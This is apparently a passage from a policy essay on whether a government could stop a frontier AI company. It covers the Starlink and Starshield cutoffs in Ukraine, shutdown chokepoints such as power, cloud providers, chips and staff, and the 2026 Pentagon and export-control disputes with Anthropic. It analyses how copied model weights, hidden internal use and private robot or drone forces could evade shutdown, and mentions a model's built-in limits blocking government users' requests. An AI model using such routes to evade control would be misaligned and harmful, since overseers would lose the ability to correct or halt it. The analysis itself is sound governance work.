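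In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage near Beryslav, in the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022. Reuters cited three people familiar with the matter, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. Brovko writes in the Ukrainian outlet Babel that engineers in California switched off at least a hundred terminals, which disrupted a plan to encircle Russian troops. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) reports that surveillance drones went dark and long-range artillery had trouble aiming. SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate.

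The Pentagon began buying satellite service for Ukraine from SpaceX under a contract in 2023, but the contract does not seem to have settled who was in charge. By 2026 Ukrainian units were relying on Starshield, the company's military-grade version of the service. In mid-October, new restrictions disrupted it without warning. One drone commander quoted in AP's *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine’s forces* (2026) said the shutdown lasted only a day, but that his regiment lost drones and some missions failed.

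A speed limit on moving terminals lasted longer. A European official said on October 22 that the limit was still about 100 miles per hour (Arhirova, 2026, *'It wasn’t me, and I don’t think it was Elon'*). *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* (Averre, 2026) reports that the restrictions made some of Ukraine's most effective interceptor drones practically useless. Starshield was working again by October 24, more than a week after the first reports, according to *Starshield systems unlocked in Ukraine after military restrictions* (Hallas, 2026).

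Who made the decision remains in dispute. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cites sources who attributed it to the White House. Four days later, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributed it to Musk. President Trump denied giving the order and doubted that Musk had. Vice President Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk, while the secretaries of state and defense denied that the administration was involved. Musk referred questions to the Pentagon.

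If the White House gave the order, the government was using the company at Ukraine's expense. If Musk gave it, a contractor changed a service that the US government had bought for an ally at war. Even then, SpaceX would not have outmaneuvered Washington, because the service came back within weeks. Congress could not find out which had happened, and that is more worrying for premise 4. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to Musk on November 20 that SpaceX had not substantively answered his staff's repeated requests for a briefing (Himes 2026). Himes still did not know which parts of Ukraine had service.

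Himes threatened to withhold support for funding other SpaceX systems until he got answers. According to Mollman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*, he also told the director of national intelligence that his committee could not fund "government systems that the government will not fully control". Himes was due to become the committee's chairman in January and could try to block money through the annual intelligence bill. Senator Blumenthal also opened an inquiry. By late November, neither the threat nor the inquiry had cost SpaceX any funding.

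Allied governments began to look for other suppliers. *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine's Starlink outage, experts say* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the outage would probably cost American space companies business. By December, Ukraine was finding ways around Starlink's limits (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*). But Averre notes that OneWeb, Europe's only large alternative, has more than 600 satellites but uses heavy terminals that cost up to $10,000. The European Union does not expect to launch the first satellites of its own network, IRIS², until 2029. Ukraine's first satellite for a network of its own reached orbit in October on a SpaceX rocket, and OneWeb has booked SpaceX to launch its next 32.

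As Averre points out, an army that buys a tank controls it, but a satellite connection is a service that its owner can change at any moment. Most AI is also a service. A government can reduce the risk by running a copy of the model on its own computers, where the company can't switch it off. During an intelligence explosion, however, a copy without updates would soon be obsolete, and an army that wanted the newest version would have to go back to the company.

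### How much already depends on frontier companies

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. That number is a poor measure of dependence because many of those people could switch to another assistant in an afternoon. Switching would annoy them, but TikTok's experience suggests that annoyed users don't reliably stop Congress from acting. A business that has connected thousands of agents to its accounts and customer records would find it much harder to switch, but it adds very little to the weekly total.

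Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. By December 4 its shares stood about 45% above the offer price, which implies a value of around $2.2 trillion. An order shutting the company down would wipe out much of that, so its shareholders, including ordinary savers, now have a reason to oppose one. But the valuation also gives the government leverage, because it depends on profits the government could prevent, and a hostile announcement from Washington could cut it by billions of dollars in an hour.

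Government use matters most here, but the public figures are a poor measure of its depth. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it opened an AI platform to about three million military and civilian staff, starting with Google's Gemini. Nextgov reports that the National Security Agency was using the latest version of Mythos when it temporarily lost access in June 2026. A better measure would be how many days each agency could work without its main AI supplier. No public estimate seems to exist, and the agencies themselves may not know.

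### When dependence favors the government

The main counterargument is that the company needs the government too. Its largest market is the United States, so it resembles the American banks of 2008 more than HSBC. If it withdrew its service from the army to force a concession, it would lose contracts and perhaps its freedom to operate. Most companies would never risk this. SpaceX restored Ukraine's service even though no one had yet taken any money from it.

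But one side feels the damage sooner than the other. Ukraine lost drones within a day, while Himes could threaten only money in a future budget. Mutual dependence restrains a company that expects to need government contracts in two years much more than one whose leaders believe their AI will make those contracts unimportant by then. Premise 1 describes the second kind of company.

Rival suppliers are a better protection. Cotra's Planned Obsolescence post calls ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable, so an agency could replace either one if its data and procedures were not tied to one product. That protection ends if one company gets far ahead. Rivals also help less if they share a weak point, as the European satellite operators do when they buy launches from SpaceX.

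Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, so that no company keeps the best AI to itself. Companies would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. The first rule would let officials buy the same AI that the company's executives use, but it would also put dangerous models on sale sooner. Both rules need an outsider to check compliance, so the problems of premise 4 apply here too.

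Governments also tend to impose controls on firms they can't do without. After the bank rescues, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required large banks to undergo regular stress tests and write plans for their own orderly failure. A similar law could require a frontier company to show how hospitals and armies would keep working if its models went offline. The company would then lose much of its protection, because officials could shut it down with disruption they could predict and tolerate.

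A government can still control a company it depends on if officials recognize the dependence early and can act without the company's help. Bank supervisors can close a failed bank on a Friday and reopen it under new management on Monday because many people know how to run a bank. Very few people outside the frontier AI companies know how to run one, and even fewer would if AI did the research. The government may also be too slow. Congress took almost two years after Lehman's collapse to pass Dodd-Frank, while in an intelligence explosion a company might need to stay indispensable for only a few months.

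## What a government can cut off or seize

A government that is ready to accept the disruption still needs a practical way to stop the company. People who expect the government to win think it has plenty of ways, because even a superhuman AI is software running on machines that somebody can switch off. Their argument has four premises:

- A. The AI runs on hardware at addresses the government knows.
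- B. The hardware needs electricity, chips, network links, money and people.
- C. The government can reach each of these by force.
- D. No plan the AI makes can change this before the government acts.

All five premises in the argument for the company have to hold, but the government might need only one chokepoint to work. If there were eight chokepoints, each with an independent, even chance of working, at least one would work more than 99% of the time. But these chances are far from independent, because the same few officials have to decide to use any of the chokepoints.

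### Where the machines are

Premise A is well supported for large sites. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track AI data centers, and by late November 2026 it had listed 96. Together, their computing hardware can draw 15.1 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City's peak demand. The four largest by power are all in the United States. The table gives their computing power as an equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard for comparison.

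| Site | Location | Power for computing | H100 equivalents | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | Amazon |
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Oracle |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | 636 MW | 769,000 | Microsoft |

These power figures are estimates that fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

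Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that sites this big are hard to hide, partly because of their cooling equipment. In September the group's list covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to its *AI data centers*. If a research group can find that much from public sources, a government that can also demand utility bills and chip sales records could presumably find most of the rest within its borders. It would have less power over sites abroad, such as the fifth largest on the list, which is in Malaysia.

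Knowing which site matters is harder. A satellite image shows a building's size but not who is using the chips inside, and the user is often not the owner. Anthropic uses Amazon's New Carlisle site, and Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as the user of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1. One site can run jobs for several customers at once. Officials who suspected a company of hiding a model might therefore have to choose between shutting down everything the company used and taking the time to search the owners' records for the right machines.

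### How fast each chokepoint works

The times in this table are rough estimates, and they start when an order arrives, not when officials begin to worry.

| Chokepoint | Who controls it | Time to take effect | Public service | Training | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Utility, grid operator | Seconds, or days if the site has backup power | Stops at that site | Stops at that site | Stops at that site |
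| On-site gas power | Site owner, pipeline company | Hours to days | Stops at that site | Stops at that site | Stops at that site |
| Data-center building | Site owner, or police with a warrant | Hours | Stops at that site | Stops at that site | Stops at that site |
| Cloud landlord | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and others | Minutes to hours | Stops | Stops | Stops on rented machines |
| Network links | Telecom carriers | Minutes to hours | Stops | Can continue within one site | Can continue inside the building |
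| Chips and repair | Chip makers, site technicians | Days for repairs, months for new chips | Continues | Slows | Continues |
| Bank accounts | Banks | Minutes to freeze, weeks to stop work | Continues until suppliers act | Same | Same |
| Staff and executives | Courts, police, the staff themselves | Hours to arrest, weeks to slow work | Continues for a while | Slows, unless AI does the work | Continues |

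Electricity is the most obvious target. In Texas, a 2025 law already lets the state's grid operator remotely disconnect data centers when the grid is under extreme stress, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. Having a power plant next door doesn't exempt a site. If the plant produces 300 MW and the data center draws 500 MW, an emergency cut can still be larger than 300 MW under a July 2026 order from the state's utility commission, as the law firm White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* explains. But these powers belong to Texas and exist to prevent blackouts, so federal officials would need some other legal basis to use them against a company that was hiding a model.

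Cutting the grid connection also may not turn the machines off. Utility Dive describes a voluntary program under the same Texas law, in which users of 75 MW or more can either reduce their demand or switch to backup generators when utilities ask. Both help the grid equally, but a data center on backup power keeps working. In July 2024, after a power line fault in northern Virginia, about 60 data centers switched to backup power almost simultaneously. The grid lost 1,500 MW of demand, and its operators had to act quickly to keep it stable. A government that disconnected a huge site without warning could cause similar instability for other customers. However, backup generators often have fuel for only a day or two, and officials can stop further deliveries.

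Some sites don't rely on the grid. Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centers, counted 1,498 MW of gas turbines operating at Colossus 1 and 2 in mid-2026. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that data centers worldwide had about 2 GW of on-site gas power that March and planned about 114 GW, mostly in the United States. Marshall's *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* (2026) reports that 30% of planned data-center capacity is to use power that the developers build themselves. Most of these sites will still need a gas pipeline, so the state can shut them down by ordering the pipeline's owner to close a valve, though this is slower and involves more companies than cutting off grid power.

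A government's best way to restrict OpenAI and Anthropic is probably through their cloud providers. Both companies own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A provider can close a customer's account remotely, which stops public service, training and internal use together. The government would have to order all the providers to do this at about the same time, or the company could move its most important work to one that had not yet received the order.

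Cloud providers may also be reluctant to cut off an AI company. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic and would lose money if it stopped operating. But they have far larger businesses to protect, so they would probably obey a lawful order. Such an order would work much less well against Google's own AI, because Google would have to shut down part of its own business.

Cutting a company's network links would quickly stop it from serving the public. The Communications Act lets the president close telecommunications facilities during a war or the threat of one, though a company could dispute whether its conduct amounted to such a threat. The cutoff would mostly affect customers. Training could continue because the chips at a site exchange data over internal cables, and people in the building could keep using the model.

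A government can easily cut off a company's supply of new chips, but doing so works slowly. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and that only a handful of suppliers make the memory and equipment those factories need. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. If its rivals grew at that pace and OpenAI got no new chips, it would fall to a quarter of their computing power in a year. That would cripple it in an ordinary market, but an intelligence explosion driven by software alone could be over by then.

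Withholding repairs would work faster. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Faults in the chips or their memory caused roughly half. Without technicians, a large training run might start failing within days. A finished model in use would be less vulnerable, because losing one copy does not interrupt the others.

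A bank can freeze a company's account in minutes, but the company's computers keep running until an unpaid supplier switches them off. Large AI companies would reach that point sooner than most firms. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, or about $137 million a day, and few suppliers would extend that much credit to a customer whose accounts were frozen. Even an unlawful freeze can last for years. In February 2006 the Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while it investigated possible links to terrorism. A federal judge did not rule the freeze unconstitutional until August 2009.

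Arresting researchers would have stopped a frontier company a few years ago. Barnett observes that few people can meaningfully advance the most capable AI, so a government can track them more easily, but that restricting researchers would do much less if AI did the research. Executives still matter because they have to carry out most of the government's other orders. A chief executive who expects to go to prison for ignoring a shutdown order will usually comply, so the police don't have to find the right building themselves.

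### Why closing the product is not enough

A government could take a company's product off the market without affecting its automated research. The company serves the public through apps and APIs that it can shut down in an afternoon, and anyone can confirm the shutdown by trying to log in. The company's internal use of its models runs on rented machines and is harder for outsiders to check. The US government's June 2026 directive restricted access to some of Anthropic's models, which is not the same as stopping the company from using them itself.

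Shutting down a company's product could even speed up its research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving users. A company with the same split that lost its users but kept its chips could roughly double the computing power it gave to research. It would lose the revenue that pays for the chips, but it might have enough cash for a plan that needed only three months. Officials who wanted to slow automated research would also have to limit the company's computing power.

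A government would also need different measures to stop training than to stop internal use. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. According to figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts each, about as much as an average American home. A government can stop most training by closing or monitoring the big sites. To stop all internal use of a finished model, it would have to reach every small group of machines that might hold a copy.

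How much a cutoff or seizure matters depends on what the company is doing. Automated research needs tens of thousands of agents and many experiments, so it could not continue at a small, hidden site. Legal and political advice for three executives might need only a few copies of the model. A government could therefore end an intelligence explosion but fail to cut off the strategic advice that the company had already learned to use.

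### The company's own stop button

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with different safeguards. For research, OpenAI built a central system that tracks its models' work and can halt it. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops output if it fails.

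If the government could order the company to press this button, officials could halt one suspicious research project without cutting off service to hospitals and businesses. The company would then lose much of the protection it gets from being indispensable. Officials also would not have to persuade five landlords or send anyone to Indiana, so nearly all the delay would come from people deciding what to do. OpenAI once needed more than two and a half hours to end a misbehaving agent's run, and a federal agency would be unlikely to act faster.

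The button works only on machines that the company has connected to it. A company with a secret model would have a reason not to connect the machines running it, and officials who saw every known job stop might wrongly conclude that they had stopped everything. They would need their own inspectors, or records from the landlords, to check what was still running. The button also doesn't delete the model, so the company could restart it.

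*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. The proposal is for a worldwide halt, but a single government would need the same three things. OpenAI has built some of the technology for its own research, and the emergency bills in Congress would supply some of the legal authority. The institution is the least developed part, since no federal agency is known to be responsible for monitoring what runs on the computers used for AI. The institution would also need limits, because a president could otherwise use the switch to punish a company for criticism.

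### What would survive a shutdown

The main weakness in premise A is that model weights can be copied. Barnett estimates that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody has found a reliable way to prove that all the copies of a model are gone. Many places have the hardware to run a copy, because most of the world's AI computing power is probably outside the frontier companies, according to Epoch AI.

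Small sites are much harder to find than New Carlisle. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Many of the smaller ones use electricity much like a large hotel, a hospital or a heavily refrigerated supermarket, so power records alone would not reveal them. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down AI that stays inside data centers is technically fairly simple, but a shutdown may not be feasible if the AI has spread to personal computers.

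Saving a copy of the model would not save the company, however. A 0.1 MW site could run about 75 H100s, roughly one ten-thousandth of the computing power at New Carlisle. The people running it would have no customers, no lawful income and little prospect of training a better model soon. They might still publish the copy, which the government could not undo, or use it for cyberattacks. But premise 3 requires them to stay far ahead of everyone else, and they could no longer do that.

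This gap will shrink. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If that continued, it would take a little over eight years at the slowest rate, and a little over two at the fastest, before the 75-chip site could train a model that needs all of New Carlisle today. Automated research could shorten this further. Barnett therefore wants governments to track chips now, and to steer small buyers toward renting computing power in large data centers so that fewer chips end up at unmonitored sites.

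A shutdown can also harm the state that orders it. The government loses a supplier and may cut off other customers who share the building, including its own agencies. If these harms make officials hesitate long enough for copies of the AI to spread, or for the company to acquire some means of resisting them, premise D would fail even if the AI were not especially clever.

### When a company can defend itself

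If a company had its own weapons, police could not simply walk into its buildings. The chokepoints would still exist, but the government would have to fight for them. Forethought points out that building a significant military force today takes many people a long time, so others would notice a private army and stop it before it could challenge the state. AI could reduce both the time and the number of people needed. One project's AI might do more thinking about weapons in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and robots could do the manufacturing without human workers who might reveal it.

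Besides thinking, the company would have to build things, which takes time. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in April 1941, with the government's full support, and did not reach its target of one bomber an hour until 1944. Tesla's Shanghai factory was exceptionally fast, and it still delivered its first cars about a year after construction began in January 2019. Data centers, which AI companies urgently want to finish, take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, according to Epoch AI. If AI made all of this ten times as fast, a two-year project would still take about ten weeks, most of a three-month lead.

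Some steps may be impossible to speed up, such as waiting for another firm to deliver machine tools. People outside the company would also know about these orders. A secret weapons factory would need land, a large power supply and many motors and batteries, and making explosives in the United States requires a federal license. A company might hide the purpose of one small workshop, but a factory that could arm a force large enough to resist the state would be very hard to keep secret for a year. Forethought itself considers a direct and secret military build-up by a chief executive "riskier and less plausible" than its other scenarios.

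An open build-up seems more likely to work. In one Forethought scenario, a company with a near-monopoly on advanced AI earns trillions of dollars and openly builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones. Officials would have seen and taxed every factory, but they would not have known how quickly the factories could change what they made or whom the robots would obey. Since 2022 Ukrainian soldiers have turned hobby drones into weapons in small workshops, so converting civilian products need not take long.

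For most of this time, however, the factories would give the government more to cut off. They need power, parts and computer chips, and their locations are known. The company could put turbines on its own land, but it could not easily make its own advanced chips. Barnett notes that new chip manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Until the company could provide and defend the whole supply chain itself, the government could stop the robots in the same way as the data centers.

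The government also has military options. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could disable a rival country's AI project relatively easily, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on its data centers. The company's own government would find this easier in some ways, because it controls the territory and would not risk war with another country. But it would be destroying machines that its own economy depends on, and a company with superhuman hacking skills might block the cyberattacks.

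A frontier AI company might not need to build weapons if it could hack the army's autonomous ones. The government's advantage in force therefore depends partly on how it equips its army. A company would find it much harder to paralyze an army that buys autonomous weapons from several suppliers, keeps human crews for some of its forces and lets no single person command too many machines.

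## Washington's actions against Anthropic in 2026

The US government acted against Anthropic in 2026 by issuing orders, without using soldiers or cutting off power. In February the Pentagon tried to punish the company for refusing a contract term, and in June the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's best models. Both orders took effect within hours, but a judge struck down much of the first and the government withdrew the second.

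### The dispute over military use

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that these two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

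In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote surveillance law. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. As Lin later pointed out, the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

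Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation about an hour later.

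Most agencies obeyed quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to do the same. This deadline is the closest thing to a public estimate of how long the military would need to replace Claude, though officials may have chosen a round number.

Hegseth's announcement, a social media post, also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google rent computers to Anthropic and also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Read literally, the order would have made them choose between the two customers, and Anthropic could have lost the computers it uses to train and run its models. Anthropic kept operating, so its cloud providers evidently did not cut it off. Lin later ruled that Hegseth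 had no authority to order such a boycott.

The formal letter that Anthropic received on March 4 was much narrower, and excluded the company only from contracts involving national security systems. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". Two days earlier Michael had written the memo in which he called the company hostile and an unacceptable threat.

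### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had invoked two laws, and companies have to challenge them in different courts. Anthropic went to both courts on March 9.

| | Older law (section 3252) | 2018 law (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | Blocked the government's measures on March 26 | Refused to suspend the designation on April 8 |
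| Main ruling | For Anthropic on August 27 | For the government, 2–1, on September 25 |
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | A supplier that can control or limit a system, whatever its motive |
| Retaliation for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Still open in the fall | The government's appeal of the March order | Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court |

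Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for years and had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. It first recorded a supply-chain concern after the public quarrel, in a four-page memo that Michael finished one business day after Hegseth announced the designation.

The government warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. It backed away from this claim after Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the military has installed it. The government still worried that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version before delivering it. This is a reasonable concern for an army, and it resembles the secret loyalties that Forethought fears. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model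 whose workings nobody fully understands, so the concern applies to Anthropic's rivals too. The government singled out Anthropic only because it no longer trusted the company.

The appeals court took a different view of a similar law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. Limits built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation. Lin had examined one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

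Much of the disagreement between the appeals judges was over the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology industry group, the majority took it to mean skillful control, even without bad intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. She thought that under the majority's reading, a contractor that openly enforces terms the Pentagon finds unreasonable would count as a supply-chain risk.

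The Pentagon also has defenders outside the government. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the Pentagon could simply stop buying from the company if it did not trust it. That is a strong but incomplete answer to Thayer's concern, because Claude also reaches the military inside other contractors' products, and the Pentagon would need some rule to keep it out of those.

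Neither ruling had settled the matter by late 2026. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In California, the government's appeal of the March injunction was still open in October, and *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse) mentions no separate appeal of the August ruling.

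For the time being, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems, but the government could not enforce the wider boycott or the ban on other agencies. Lin's ruling did not require any agency to buy from Anthropic.

The government's haste hurt it in court. It carried out its threat three days after making it, but the required risk assessment came from the wrong official, and the record didn't show what milder measures the Pentagon had considered. Lin counted both failures against the government. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly. In a real emergency, officials might have to choose between a fast order that a judge could soon block and a slower one more likely to survive. The fast order may be enough if the company's lead is short, since the boycott stood for 27 days before Lin blocked it.

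### Why the government came back

Much of the early damage to Anthropic came from customers who feared the government. More than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about dealing with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. By September it was telling the appeals court that the designation had already cost it billions in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

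Yet Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion. This does not show that the government's measures were harmless. When the government cited the company's rising value in court, Lin replied that her injunction had restored normal business. But the Pentagon's designation under the 2018 law was still in force when the shares went on sale, so investors apparently thought Anthropic could prosper without the military.

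The government also had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many to choose from, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. People who doubt premise 3 would expect this.

But on April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos, which was far better than other models at finding software flaws. Anthropic briefed senior officials in several agencies before making it available outside the company, and on April 17 Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. Lin cites news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use the model. The March injunction had lifted the ban on such use but did not require it. Anthropic's lead in one valuable skill was apparently enough to bring agencies back within two months of the president's announcement that the government didn't need the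 company.

This only weakly supports premise 5. The agencies knew what they were getting, so Anthropic had not outmaneuvered anyone. Still, if Anthropic had a much larger lead in many skills, officials might find it harder to give up its AI each time they wanted to punish the company.

### The export-control letter of June 12

The second confrontation began when Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before it gave any foreign person access to its Mythos or Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the rule covered foreign persons anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic reportedly had about 90 minutes' notice.

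The letter applied only to foreign users, but Anthropic said it had no way to block them alone on such short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. American businesses lost access, and the National Security Agency temporarily did too. Officials may not have foreseen this, since they acted before anyone had worked out how Anthropic could comply.

The Commerce Department regularly sends private letters of this kind to chip companies, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. It adds that the government had not published the letter or its reasons for it, and that it was unclear why it had singled out Anthropic.

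The legal basis was also new. The department had said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no underlying code or technology is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power now. But Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave some factual support to the department's fear that foreign military intelligence services might use them. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

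On June 26 a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that the government had approved the model for a group of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The government withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic had needed longer than that to get its first injunction after the February orders. Like Truman's seizure of the steel mills, the order took effect well before a court could have stopped it.

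### Whether the letter reached internal use

Under the letter, Anthropic's foreign employees needed a license to use the restricted models, even at the company's own offices. The June 26 exemption covered them for Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5. U.S. permanent residents normally don't count as foreign persons under export rules, so the restriction probably applied mainly to staff abroad and those on temporary visas.

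Frontier companies hire from all over the world, so losing those employees' work for two weeks could slow a research team. But American employees could keep using both models, and nothing in Mayer Brown's account suggests that the letter limited training, work on successor models or the use of AI agents in research. The letter would not have stopped three American executives from using Mythos to plan a political strategy.

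There is no evidence that Anthropic broke the rule about its foreign staff. But the letter is not known to have given officials any way to check whether a foreign engineer was still using Mythos inside the company.

### The GPT-5.6 preview and the charge of unofficial licensing

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day of the second letter to Anthropic. It had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and the government asked it to start with a small group of partners whose participation OpenAI had disclosed to officials. OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the delay "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The government had delayed a major product for about 12 days without any known legal order.

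Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounted to licensing. The think tank, which is usually critical of Trump, points out that his June 2 executive order said it did not authorize any mandatory license for new AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models, and two weeks after that OpenAI delayed its launch at the government's request. In the think tank's view, the export controls were an implicit threat to every developer, so developers were no longer really free to refuse such requests.

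The administration's case rests on that same clause in the order and on OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. The danger was also real, since models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws could help criminals and foreign spies. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

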